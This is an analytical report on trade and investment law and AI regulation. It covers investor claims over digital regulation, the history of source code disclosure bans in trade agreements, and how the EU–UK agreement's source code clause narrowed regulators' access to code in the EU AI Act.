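States won two cases over government contracts for digital services. Neustar, an American data company, lost a claim against Colombia over the contract to run the country's ".co" internet addresses. It had also accused Colombia of sharing proprietary information with its competitors. In May 2026 a divided tribunal rejected claims over Mexico City's cancelled contract for a taxi-hailing app, according to *Split Tribunal Rejects Taxicab App Developers' Claims Against Mexico* (Mealey's, 2026).

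The largest recent threat of an investor claim over the regulation of a digital platform concerns Coupang, an American-listed online retailer that does most of its business in South Korea. After a data breach affecting more than 37 million users, two of its American shareholders, Greenoaks and Altimeter, gave notice in January 2026 that they intended to bring arbitration claims against South Korea. Their *Notice of Intent to Bring Arbitration Claims Against the Republic of Korea* (2026) alleges violations of the country's trade agreement with the United States. Greenoaks held over $1.1 billion of Coupang stock and Altimeter about $210 million, according to Axios' *U.S. investors sue South Korea over Coupang "discrimination"* (2026). Three more shareholders gave notice in February (Financial News' *Three More Coupang Shareholders File ISDS Notices of Intent* (2026)).

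The notice started a 90-day negotiation period. In March the first two shareholders withdrew a related petition for American trade sanctions but kept the treaty claim open. There is no public sign that they had formally begun arbitration by late 2026. Lightfoot and colleagues also report that Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, threatened an $8 billion claim after the Dutch government intervened in the company on security grounds.

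The Coupang dispute is relevant to AI because the shareholders, not the company, threatened to sue. The founder of Greenoaks sits on Coupang's board but says he acted independently of it. An AI developer that wanted good relations with Norland's regulator might be unable to stop an investment fund from bringing a claim.

### Testing and publication in Norland

An expropriation claim over the confidential safety test would probably fail, because after the laboratory has examined the weights, the developer still has them, can still sell access to the model and has revealed nothing to its rivals. A claim of unfair treatment would need something more, such as a broken promise or a laboratory that delayed only foreign models. If an employee leaked the weights, the developer would have a much better case. Many treaties promise investments "full protection and security", and Lightfoot and colleagues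 think this could cover the theft of digital assets.

Publication is riskier because nobody can make published information secret again. For Norland's summary of training data, the risk depends largely on what the tribunal treats as the investment. Suppose a developer's choice of data is a secret worth $50 million and its whole business in Norland is worth $1 billion. Full publication would destroy all of the investment's value if the secret counts as a separate investment, but only 5% if the investment is the whole business, which is too little for expropriation. The tribunal in the Uruguayan case looked at the business as a whole. Norland's summary would also reveal only part of the secret, so the actual loss would probably be smaller.

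A law that made developers publish their weights would be much harder to defend. A company that sells access to a closed model would be in much the same position as GSI, because its competitors could take its product for free. Norland could reduce the risk by applying the rule only to models released after the law passed, so that developers could decide whether to enter the market on those terms.

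The duty to pay authors is less likely to amount to expropriation, unless the public board set the rate so high that no developer could operate. But Lightfoot and colleagues expect that laws making AI companies pay news publishers could lead to investment disputes.

### Which developers can sue

A company's right to sue depends on which treaties its country of incorporation has signed, so American and Chinese developers have very different options in the main markets.

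| Host state | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | None under the current North American agreement | 2012 treaty |
| Mexico | Mostly limited to direct expropriation and discrimination | 2008 treaty |
| South Korea | 2007 trade agreement | Several treaties |
| Japan | None | 2012 treaty with Japan and South Korea |
| Germany | None | 2003 treaty |
| United Kingdom | None | 1986 treaty, only on the amount of compensation for expropriation |

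The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other. The United States has investment treaties with nine EU members in central and eastern Europe, including Poland and Romania, but not with the EU itself. An American developer that objected to a European Commission inspection under the AI Act would therefore have to sue one of those nine states, which could reply that the Commission had carried out the inspection.

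A company without a suitable treaty may be able to sue through an affiliate. The United States and Canada no longer let each other's investors bring treaty claims, but an American developer could own its Canadian business through a Singapore company and sue under the CPTPP. Canada could deny the agreement's protection if the Singapore company had no substantial business activities. Huawei held its Swedish business through a Dutch subsidiary and still sued under the treaty between China and Sweden, because that treaty can protect indirect shareholdings.

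An investor has to have its corporate structure in place before a dispute is foreseeable. Philip Morris lost its claim against Australia because it restructured after that point. *Westmoreland Mining Holdings LLC v. Government of Canada* (Longobardo, 2025) examines whether the claimant must be the same company that held the investment when the state acted. The tribunal in that case held that it must, and rejected the claim of a coal company that had acquired its mines later, in a bankruptcy. This could matter if one AI developer bought another to take over its claim.

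Older Chinese treaties often have narrow arbitration clauses, as the one with Britain does, but an investor may try to use a broader clause from another treaty by invoking a most-favoured-nation rule. Most investment treaties contain such a rule, as does TRIPS. In June 2026 the Swedish Supreme Court accepted that the rule could cover dispute resolution and let an investor use another treaty's arbitration clause (*An arbitral tribunal has been deemed competent*, 2026). The court relied mainly on the wording of that particular rule, and arbitrators have long disagreed about the issue.

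### Do these claims make governments retreat?

The best evidence of regulatory chill comes from governments that changed policy during a dispute. Vattenfall, a Swedish energy company, brought a claim against Germany in 2009 over the permits for a coal-fired power station in Hamburg. Under the 2011 settlement, the city relaxed its limits on the plant's use of river water. But Vattenfall was also suing in a German court, so Hamburg might have relaxed the limits anyway.

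A claim can also affect countries that are not party to it. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of the cases against Australia before introducing plain packaging, and it did not pass its law until 2016. This delay fits the research finding that Philip Morris's claims slowed tobacco regulation elsewhere, though New Zealand was also waiting for the WTO case. For a small country, the cost of defending a case can matter as much as the chance of losing it. Uruguay reportedly considered smaller health warnings in 2010, until a foundation set up by the American businessman Michael Bloomberg offered to help pay for its defence.

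Recent disputes over digital platforms are harder to interpret. Uber gave notice of a claim against Colombia in December 2019, after an order against its ride-hailing service. A Colombian court revoked the order a few months later, and Uber never registered a claim. No public evidence shows that the court acted because of the threat. South Korea, by contrast, fined Coupang in June 2026, five months after the first notice of a claim. Kim's *South Korea disputes US congressional report claiming discrimination against Seattle-based Coupang* (2026) gives the fine as a record 625 billion won, while The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026) gives 423 billion. A Seoul court rejected Coupang's challenge in November.

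Lightfoot and colleagues predict more claims as governments regulate technology. Two of the three work for Cooley, a law firm that stands to gain from such disputes, and their own evidence gives some reason to doubt the prediction. They found few cases by technology companies, and most of those were not about new regulation. They also note that these companies generally prefer to settle, and that suing the government of an important market is often unattractive. But a settlement can include a weaker rule, and the public may never learn that the company had threatened a claim.

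## How trade agreements came to forbid demands for source code, up to 2020

Between 2007 and 2015, China and India drew up rules that would have made foreign companies show officials the source code of security software, telecoms equipment and banking systems. No treaty clearly forbade this, because on the narrow reading of Article 39 of TRIPS a government may demand to see secret code. The United States, Japan and the EU at first relied on diplomatic pressure and general trade rules. From 2015 they also began to write specific bans on such demands into their trade agreements.

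### Security products in China, 2007 to 2010

In August 2007 China notified the WTO's TBT committee of draft rules for 13 kinds of information security product, including secure routers, backup systems and anti-spam software. *Computer security rules stir debate* (China Law & Practice, 2008) quotes an early 2008 announcement that nobody could sell or import these products without a certificate from May 2009. The announcement gave few details of what companies would have to disclose. A Chinese official told American diplomats that products above a certain security level would need a source code review, according to a leaked cable (WikiLeaks, 2008). The official added that the Common Criteria, an international system for certifying secure products, also required this review at its higher levels.

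In October 2008 the United States objected in the committee that other countries demanded such certificates only for sensitive government and national security uses, while China wanted them for ordinary commercial products (WTO, *Questions and Comments from the United States to China*, 2008). In April 2009 China dropped the requirement for commercial sales. The requirement still applied to products the government buys, with a new deadline of May 2010, as USTR (2009) noted in welcoming the change.

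This concession also made the rules harder to challenge. According to Japan, China said that the TBT agreement did not apply to government purchases (WTO's *Questions and Comments from Japan to China* (2009)). China had also not signed the WTO's separate agreement on government procurement, which would have obliged it to treat foreign and Chinese suppliers equally. The EU worried that state-owned companies in energy, telecoms, banking and insurance would count as government buyers, and asked China to confirm that they would not (WTO's *China's Transitional Review Mechanism* (2009)).

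Suppliers mainly feared that their secrets would reach competitors. Trade groups pointed out that the panels reviewing foreign products included employees of rival Chinese companies, McDonald (2010) reported in *US, Europe press China to drop tech security rule*. China said it needed the information for national security, but the head of a state-approved business group had said the rules would shield Chinese suppliers from foreign rivals, which held 70% of the market. The dispute was still going in February 2021, when the TBT committee's agenda listed a complaint by the EU and Japan, already raised 30 times, about China's rules on information security products (WTO (2021)).

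### Telecoms equipment in India, 2009 to 2011

In December 2009, India issued its first rules to protect its phone networks from hidden flaws and spying. The rules required operators to make foreign manufacturers transfer the technology for all critical equipment and software to Indian manufacturers within three years, according to Nishith Desai Associates (2010), a law firm.

In July 2010 the government replaced this with a contract that every operator had to sign with its suppliers. India's Department of Telecommunications' *A Template of the Agreement Between Telecom Service Provider and the Vendor* (2010) required a supplier to deposit its encrypted source code in escrow, with an independent custodian. The accompanying licence terms, India's Department of Telecommunications' *Amendment to the National Long Distance Service License Agreement* (2010), let government experts inspect the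 code at any time to look for security hazards, or for a criminal investigation. If anyone found a security breach, the operator would pay 500 million rupees for each purchase order plus the full value of the contract.

Encryption and an independent custodian would have guarded the code better than a panel that included competitors' staff. But once the custodian released the code, the operator could modify it, and foreign suppliers feared operators would use it to build rival products. Industry sources said full compliance was nearly impossible because a device such as a mobile phone contains other companies' software, under licences that forbid the manufacturer to pass on the code (*India Scraps Telecom Rules Opposed By U.S., But Some Questions Remain*, Inside U.S. Trade, 2011).

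Suppliers stopped signing contracts, and more than $1 billion of business stalled. According to Kelley Drye's *India's New Telecom Regulations*, the prime minister's office asked the Department of Telecommunications to look for an alternative to escrow in international practice. In April 2011 USTR listed the rules as a trade barrier, and on 31 May India withdrew them, having never fully applied them. The department's new terms, set out in its *Amendment to the Unified Access Service License Agreement* (2011), made the contract template optional and required operators to buy equipment tested against Indian or international standards. The government kept the right to inspect suppliers' hardware, software and designs. One industry source thought the lost contracts might have persuaded India more than the foreign pressure did.

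### Bank technology in China, 2014 to 2015

In September 2014 China's banking regulator set a target for banks to make 75% of their information technology "secure and controllable" by 2019. Schaub (2015), a lawyer in China, attributes the policy partly to Edward Snowden, whose disclosures about the American surveillance programme PRISM alerted China to its banks' dependence on foreign suppliers. Under detailed guidelines issued a few months later, suppliers of certain hardware and software would have to file their source code with the regulator and set up research centres in China. The guidelines were not law, but banks could hardly ignore them because they came from their regulator.

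The United States enlisted Japan and the EU to press China to halt its bank rules (Hughes, *Global push aims to change China's mind on bank rules*, 2015) and put questions to China at the WTO in March 2015. USTR then said the rules might conflict with several WTO agreements (Reuters, *U.S. trade office says Chinese laws may breach WTO rules*, 2015). China suspended the guidelines in a notice dated 13 April. A senior official told foreign trade associations that parts of them did not fit China's national principles and needed revision, according to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*. Later that year the regulator told Microsoft, IBM and Cisco that it would seek opinions on a new version, Asian Legal Business reported.

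In each of these episodes the government made large concessions within two years, although no treaty clause on source code bound it and no WTO panel had ruled. This weakens the argument that a new prohibition was necessary. But China kept its rules for government purchases and only suspended those for banks, and companies had no assurance that the demands would not return.

### Japan's proposal and the Pacific agreement, 2015 to 2018

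Japan appears to have been the first country to obtain a source code clause, in its February 2015 trade agreement with Mongolia. The Datasphere Initiative's *Negotiating competing interests in the Datasphere* lists this agreement among several with such clauses. In the same month, Japan was proposing a clause in negotiations for a Trade in Services Agreement, which were never completed. A leaked draft shows that Japan wanted to stop governments from demanding source code as a condition of providing services related to the software. The ban would have covered only mass-market software and excluded software used for critical infrastructure. The draft lists Colombia as the only objector.

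Article 14.17 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which 12 countries signed in 2016, limits when governments can demand source code. A government may not require access to, or transfer of, source code owned by another member's companies as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using their software, or products that contain it. The United States withdrew from the TPP in 2017, and the other 11 countries kept the clause in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), signed in 2018.

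The rest of the article narrows this ban. It keeps the two limits from Japan's proposal, though it defines neither "mass-market" nor "critical infrastructure". It does not affect source code terms in commercially negotiated contracts, or requirements connected with patents. A government may require a company to modify its code to comply with the law, but the article does not expressly let officials read the code to check that it has. The whole electronic commerce chapter also excludes government procurement.

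The text became public in November 2015, and some readers feared that it would abolish free software licences, which typically require anyone who passes on a modified program to share its code. The Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal advice to free software projects, replied in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015) that the ban did not cover these licences because they were contracts between private parties. It suspected that Japan had added the clause late and that other governments had accepted it because they thought the problem it addressed did not exist. The problem did exist, since China had suspended its bank guidelines only seven months before the text became public.

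Yet the CPTPP clause would have done little about most of the demands described above, even if China and India had signed it. It would have covered China's original rules for commercial products such as anti-spam software, but not the version for government purchases. India could have argued that phone networks were critical infrastructure and that network equipment was not a mass-market product, and China could have argued much the same about banking systems.

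### Wider bans, 2018 to 2020

The main agreements that followed dropped both limits. Their clauses apply to all software, whether a company sells it to millions of people or writes it for one power station. The table compares these agreements with the CPTPP.

| Agreement and year of signature | Software covered | Which demands it bans | Algorithms named? | Who may still demand access under the clause |
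|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 (2018) | Mass-market, except for critical infrastructure | Conditions for import, distribution, sale or use | No | Patent authorities and courts in patent disputes |
| EU–Japan, Article 8.73 (2018) | All | All | No | Courts, tribunals and competition authorities remedying breaches of competition law; authorities enforcing intellectual property rights |
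| USMCA, Article 19.16 (2018) | All | Conditions for import, distribution, sale or use | Yes | Regulators and courts, for a specific investigation or proceeding |
| US–Japan, Article 17 (2019) | All | Conditions for import, distribution, sale or use | Yes | Same as USMCA |
| EU–UK, Article 207 (2020) | All | All | No | Courts and tribunals; competition authorities; regulators protecting public safety online; authorities enforcing intellectual property rights |

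USMCA is the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, and the EU–UK agreement is the Trade and Cooperation Agreement that followed Brexit.

The American and European clauses differ most in the demands they ban. The CPTPP and the American agreements bar governments from requiring a company to show its source code as a condition of entering or staying on the market. This ban does not cover a judge's order to produce code as evidence in a contract dispute, because the company can go on selling its software whatever the outcome. The EU's clauses lack this condition and ban demands of every kind, including such court orders, so they need a list of exceptions for courts and authorities. A demand that is not on the list must pass the tests in the agreement's general or security exceptions.

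The EU's agreement with Japan lets competition authorities demand source code to remedy a violation, while its agreement with the UK also lets them do so to prevent one. The UK agreement also has an exception for public safety online, quoted in Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, which requires safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Article 207 of that agreement confirms that the general exceptions apply to certification procedures, which implies that a rule requiring companies to show their code to obtain a certificate can breach the ban, and that the government must then justify it. EU trade officials later invoked Article 207 during the drafting of the AI Act.

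Under USMCA, a regulator or court may require a company to preserve its code and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The agreement also requires safeguards against leaks, and a footnote adds that disclosure to the authorities does not end the code's status as a trade secret. This exception would not have covered the Chinese bank guidelines, because they required suppliers to file code in advance, without suspicion of any particular company. Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits*, reads the exceptions in all these clauses as limited to individual cases. On that reading, they would not cover laws that require routine audits.

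### The addition of algorithms

USMCA and the US–Japan agreement also protect "an algorithm expressed in that source code". USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or obtaining a result, which covers the small lender's method of guessing and adjusting. Copyright does not protect this method, but USMCA bars governments from demanding it as a condition of sale. The definition does not clearly cover the two weights, because they are not a sequence of steps.

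Irion doubts that naming algorithms makes a decisive difference, because the ordinary meaning of "source code" already includes an algorithm written in code. That is true if a regulator asks for the code itself, but less clear if it asks a lender only for a plain-English description of its method. The CPTPP would allow that request, because the description would not give the regulator access to source code. Under USMCA, the lender could object that the description reveals the algorithm expressed in its code.

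### The case for the clause

Supporters make three main arguments. The first is that officials who hold a company's code may leak it or pass it to local competitors, as foreign suppliers feared in China. The company can sue the thief, but a lawsuit cannot make the code secret again, and it may be hopeless if the thief has the government's support.

A government can force a company to transfer technology without stealing it, by telling the company to hand over its code or stay out of the market. The company may agree because it needs the customers. An OECD study that Irion quotes describes concerns that governments use registration and approval procedures to obtain sensitive information they do not seem to need. A ban on demanding source code as a condition of market entry directly addresses this practice. Supporters add that the ban encourages trade by assuring developers that they can sell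 abroad without giving up their code.

The last argument is that disclosure weakens security, because every extra copy of a program's code is another target for hackers and someone who reads the code may find flaws to exploit. According to McDonald, industry researchers said in 2010 that some countries prohibited the sale of security products to banks if Chinese regulators had seen details such as the encryption code. A supplier that disclosed code to one government could thus lose customers elsewhere. These risks support strict limits on who sees code and where it is kept, but they are a weaker reason to ban all access, because an inspection can also find flaws that the developer missed, and one at the developer's offices need not create an extra copy.

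Irion objects that copyright and trade secret law already protect source code, so the clause adds protection that governments do not need. She points out that nobody accuses the EU, Japan, the UK or the United States of forcing technology transfer. They put the clause in agreements with each other to create a model for later negotiations with other countries. *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*, a study of Singapore's digital agreements, likewise says that the United States wanted to remove measures that large American technology companies saw as obstacles to their business.

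Supporters have a good answer to the first objection. If the narrow reading of Article 39 is right, existing law does little to stop regulators from demanding code, and the clause fills that gap. The second objection is harder to answer, because a promise between countries that do not make abusive demands gives companies very little protection but still binds regulators who have good reasons to look at code.

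### Who signed and who stayed out

Few trade agreements had a source code clause by 2020. Irion cites a count of 353 agreements concluded between 2000 and 2020, of which about 188 had provisions on digital trade. At least ten agreements signed by the end of 2020 had the clause. Besides the agreement with Mongolia and those in the table, they include Australia's agreements with Peru (2018), Indonesia (2019) and Singapore (2020), and the UK's with Japan (2020). The EU and Mexico also agreed on a clause in principle in 2018. Even some advanced digital agreements lacked the clause. Asian Trade Centre's *Comparing Digital Rules in Trade Agreements* compares seven, which had only two kinds of provision in common, on customs duties and on cooperation.

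The rules on source code did not become steadily stricter with each new agreement. As Mahusin and Prilliadi (2025) show in *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, the Australia–Indonesia agreement followed the CPTPP in letting governments require changes to code without expressly guaranteeing them access to it. The Australia–Singapore agreement, signed a year later, let authorities see code for investigations, enforcement and legal proceedings.

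Two Asia-Pacific agreements of 2020 left out the source code clause. They were the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, whose 15 members include China, Japan and Australia, and the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which began with Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. In WTO negotiations on electronic commerce, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Ukraine and the United States supported a clause, while China and some developing countries opposed it. The text that eventually emerged has no binding clause on source code.

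China has since applied to join the CPTPP, and membership would bind it to Article 14.17. *Navigating Source Code Disclosure Rules in International Trade Agreements*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that China's unsettled position on source code is hindering its entry to both the CPTPP and DEPA. It is unclear why this would hinder its entry to DEPA, which has no source code clause.

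New Zealand also left the clause out of its 2022 trade agreement with the UK, even though the UK had accepted broad versions in its agreements with the EU and Japan. The omission has mattered less since December 2024, when the UK joined the CPTPP, which already bound New Zealand. The CPTPP's narrower clause now applies between the two countries. It excludes software used for critical infrastructure and software that is not mass-market.

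## How a trade clause shaped the EU's AI Act, 2021 to 2024

Officials in the European Commission used the EU's trade agreement with the United Kingdom to change a draft of the AI Act, little more than three months after the agreement began to apply. The draft let authorities and outside assessors see the source code of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. The Commission's trade department wanted narrower access, in line with the agreement's source code clause, and the published proposal contained every change it asked for. This is the best documented case of such a clause affecting an AI law.

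### The note of 9 April 2021

According to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021), Irion warned members of the European Parliament and the Commission on 26 January 2021 that the EU's position on source code in trade agreements limited its ability to regulate AI. She later asked the trade department for its internal papers. One request, *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs* (2022), covered five years of documents on source code, algorithms, trade secrets and AI. The news outlet Euractiv drew on documents she had obtained when it revealed the note in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*.

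The draft gave access to source code to two kinds of body. Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments authorise to certify products before sale. Market surveillance authorities are public bodies that check products already on the market. In the passages of Euractiv's report that Most Favoured Nation quotes, the trade department thanked the digital policy department for having already amended the rules on technical documentation, and then asked for three more changes:

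- The Act should no longer give either kind of body "full" access to source code.
- Notified bodies should see the code only to assess whether a high-risk system conforms to the Act, so that nobody could interpret their power too broadly.
- Both kinds of body should have to keep the code confidential.

The European Commission published its proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), on 21 April, twelve days after the note. Both kinds of body could see source code only if they needed it to assess a high-risk system's conformity and had given reasons. Article 70 required them to protect trade secrets, "including source code".

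These changes reduced the legal risk under Article 207 of the UK agreement but did not remove it. Even limited access falls within the article's ban, and the article's exception for public safety online does not obviously cover a tool that sorts job applications. For most high-risk systems, the EU would therefore have to rely on the general exceptions and their necessity test. It could defend a power of access more easily if the power had a stated purpose and required confidentiality than if it were open-ended.

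The trade department also had negotiations to protect, because the EU was asking other WTO members to accept a source code clause. A non-governmental organisation requested the department's papers on the AI Act from April 2021 to April 2023. The Commission found 14 documents, withheld two and blacked out parts of two more. It argued that full release could weaken its position in the WTO talks and in bilateral negotiations, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*. In September 2024, after the Act had passed and some of the talks had ended, the Commission released more but kept some passages secret. The trade department may therefore have influenced the Act again after April 2021 in ways that remain unknown.

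### What the legislators changed

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament then rewrote the provisions on access. A compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2022) aimed to clarify how much information market surveillance authorities should get, "in particular" source code. The Council's later version allowed access to the code only after other checks had failed. In June 2023, Parliament proposed replacing access to source code with access to the trained models and their parameters, which include the weights. The adopted Act uses the Council's approach for market surveillance authorities and Parliament's for notified bodies.

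| Who seeks access | Draft before the note | Proposal of April 2021 | Adopted Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | "Full" access to source code | Source code, if necessary to assess conformity | Source code, if necessary to assess conformity and other checks have failed |
| Notified body | "Full" access to source code | Source code, if necessary to assess conformity | Models and parameters, if necessary to assess conformity and other checks have failed |

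Companies also pressed for limits. In June 2023, the Polish employers' group Confederation Lewiatan asked legislators to protect trade secrets and source code adequately (*EU AI Act*, 2023). The software industry group BSA objected that examining source code took great technical skill and put trade secrets at risk (Newman, *BSA Voices Concerns Over Source Code Access*, 2024). China had already objected to the authorities' access at the WTO, without success.

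### The order in which an authority must proceed

The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the adopted rules for market surveillance authorities. If an authority suspects a job-screening system of rejecting qualified women, it can first demand "full access" to the documentation and to the data the developer used to train and test the system, as far as it needs them, and remotely if necessary. It can then test the system, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

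Under Article 74(13), the authority may request the source code only if two conditions are met. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Testing and checks based on the developer's data and documentation must also "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". Because of the word "or", an authority whose tests have failed to explain the rejections does not have to try every other possible test. It might then ask for the code to see whether a programmer had written a rule that discarded applicants with gaps in their careers.

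The necessity condition also limits what an authority can look for. If it suspects that a system carries out social scoring, which the Act bans, it cannot use Article 74(13) to check for that alone, because the ban is not one of the requirements for high-risk systems. It might rely instead on the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which lets authorities inspect embedded software where necessary to assess whether a product complies with EU law. A developer would probably argue that the stricter rule in the AI Act prevails.

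Notified bodies follow a similar order under the European Commission's *Annex VII*. They examine the technical documentation and the data sets, and may ask the developer for more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests do not satisfy them, they must run their own. They can get into the models and parameters only if access is necessary, they give reasons, and all other reasonable means "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient". EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies to that access.

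Parameters are more useful than source code for many audits, as in the small lender's case. Requiring access to them also raises fewer problems under the UK agreement, which does not mention model weights. But most developers of high-risk systems never deal with a notified body, because the Act lets them assess their own compliance. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices.

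Article 78 of the text that the European Parliament (2024) approved requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect confidentiality. Authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must secure the data and delete them when no longer needed. The article allows disclosure under the exceptions in the 2016 trade secrets directive, such as whistle-blowing. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, subject to the relevant trade agreements.

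### A wider power over general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal gave the Commission no power to evaluate general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Legislators added this power, now in Article 92, during later negotiations. Article 92 restricts access to source code less than the rules for high-risk systems do.

To check whether a developer is complying with the Act, the Commission must first request documents and information under Article 91. It can begin an evaluation only if the answers are insufficient and it has consulted the AI Board, on which the member states sit. To investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, it must still consult the board but doesn't have to find the written information insufficient. In either case, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about testing and safeguards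 before demanding access to the model. The demand must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

Article 92 lets the European Commission request source code without first exhausting other means of evaluation. Under the Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". This test is looser than the one in Article 74(13), although the general principle of proportionality in EU law still applies. The Commission could, for instance, ask for a model's weights and source code at the start of an evaluation if it could explain why it needed both.

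The implementing regulation also has safeguards for developers. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer under evaluation can object that an expert lacks independence. Secrecy is weaker if the Commission later moves to fine a developer. That developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file, which might contain a competitor's documents. They may not share these documents with their client, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances.

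### When the powers apply

The Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment to the Act did not postpone it (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Full enforcement begins in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

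Market surveillance authorities also received their Article 74 powers on 2 August 2026, but they can make little use yet of their power to request source code. They may request it only to check compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed those requirements. *Article 21*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the Act, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Notified bodies assess systems against the same requirements.

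The amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, the powers of a market surveillance authority over certain AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the office can seek source code under Article 74(13) through a simple request, which the developer may decline, or through a binding decision, which the developer can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff.

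Article 75a also lets the office order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". It does not repeat the two conditions for seeing source code. The office might argue that access to a system includes its code. A developer could answer that any demand for code falls under the more specific rule in Article 74(13). No court has settled the point.

### Would the Act have said the same without the clause?

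Most Favoured Nation calls the episode proof of "digital trade rules doing something". The note shows that trade officials asked for a narrower text because of a treaty, and that they got it. But it is harder to establish whether they changed the outcome, because the Commission had other reasons to limit access and was revising much else at the time. Allen & Overy's *European Union* (2021) observed that the published proposal differed substantially from a draft leaked a week earlier.

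Two of the three changes would probably have come anyway. The 2019 regulation on market surveillance already gave authorities access to embedded software only as far as they needed it to assess compliance, and required them to respect business secrecy. EU courts can also strike down a law that restricts a right more than necessary, so a power to see all of a company's code for no stated purpose would have been vulnerable. In the memorandum published with its proposal, the European Commission justified its limits on disclosure by citing the right to intellectual property and the trade secrets directive.

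The trade agreement helps explain the deletion of "full". The trade secrets directive did not require it, because the directive leaves in place laws that make companies disclose secrets to public authorities in the public interest. The proposal also kept "full access" to training and testing data, which can be just as secret as code. A general concern for trade secrets would have been a reason to limit access to both, whereas Article 207 protects only source code. The deletion had little practical effect, though, because an authority can still ask for all of the code if it needs it.

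The strictest condition in the adopted Act is that other checks must have failed. The note did not request this condition. Legislators added it later, and no public document links it to a trade agreement. They also gave the Commission broad access to general-purpose models despite the trade clause.

The episode fits the definition of regulatory chill only loosely. Officials weakened a rule because of a treaty before anyone had brought a claim, but nothing in the published passages of the note suggests they feared a British complaint. They may have wanted EU law to match a promise the EU had just made, or to avoid undercutting the clause they were promoting at the WTO.

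Article 207 protects only software owned by British companies and individuals, but the Commission wrote one rule for all developers. American and Chinese companies therefore benefit from the narrower access too, although neither country had a source code clause with the EU when the Commission changed the draft.

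## Whether source code clauses stop audits, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act's drafters narrowed access to source code partly because of a trade agreement, but no dispute panel has ruled on whether a source code clause forbids an AI audit. Scholars took up the question in 2021. Critics of these clauses argue that they could block almost any audit, while defenders reply that regulators can still see what they need. The answer depends on the treaty, who owns the software, and the kind of audit, since an auditor who sends questions to a chatbot needs much less access than one who reads its code.

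### The critics' case

Irion (2021) makes the broadest claim, in *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*, a study for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations. She argues that the clause protects both algorithms and APIs, because developers write both in source code. If so, a law that required developers to show their code, or to let auditors query a model through an API, would breach the clause, and the state would have to justify it under the agreement's exceptions.

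She named three European plans that might conflict with the clause the EU was proposing at the WTO. The European Commission wanted certified centres to test high-risk AI before sale. A German ethics commission had recommended "always-on" supervision of potentially harmful systems through a live interface. The draft Digital Services Act gave approved researchers a right to obtain data from the largest online platforms, including through APIs. That right became law in 2022, and no government appears to have challenged it under a source code clause.

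Critics also object that the exceptions are too narrow. Irion argued in 2022 that they cover individual cases but not routine checks before release. Jones and colleagues make the same complaint about the American agreements, but find the exceptions in newer British agreements broader. The UK's digital trade agreement with Ukraine lets authorities see code for "an investigation, inspection, examination", without limiting access to a specific one, and Jones and colleagues read this as covering checks before a product goes on sale. The UK's agreement with Singapore exempts monitoring of compliance with codes of conduct and standards.

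The last complaint is that the clause covers any access a state requires, whoever receives it, while the exceptions mostly name regulators and courts. The Ukraine agreement adds any "designated conformity assessment body" without defining the term, so it is unclear whether a private audit firm counts. A trade union that wants to examine a scheduling system before an employer introduces it would not count, nor would a mediator in a dispute between an online platform and a user whose posts it has removed.

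Outsiders can be good at auditing source code. Irion cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which American academics found the code used to cheat on the tests. The exception for regulators would probably cover such experts if a regulator hired them, provided they worked under its control and kept the code secret, but it would not cover a law that opened the code to any qualified academic.

Critics have proposed either narrowing the clause or replacing it. Irion's 2021 study suggested limiting it to forced technology transfer for dishonest commercial practices, or excluding measures on algorithmic accountability. Jones and colleagues would prefer to drop the clause and protect code through the trade secrets article that many agreements already have, which would apply only to conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices". This would bring the narrow reading of Article 39 of TRIPS into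 trade agreements. It would cover the leak of a foreign supplier's code to a Chinese competitor, but not the official demand that made the leak possible, even though such demands were the reason for the clause.

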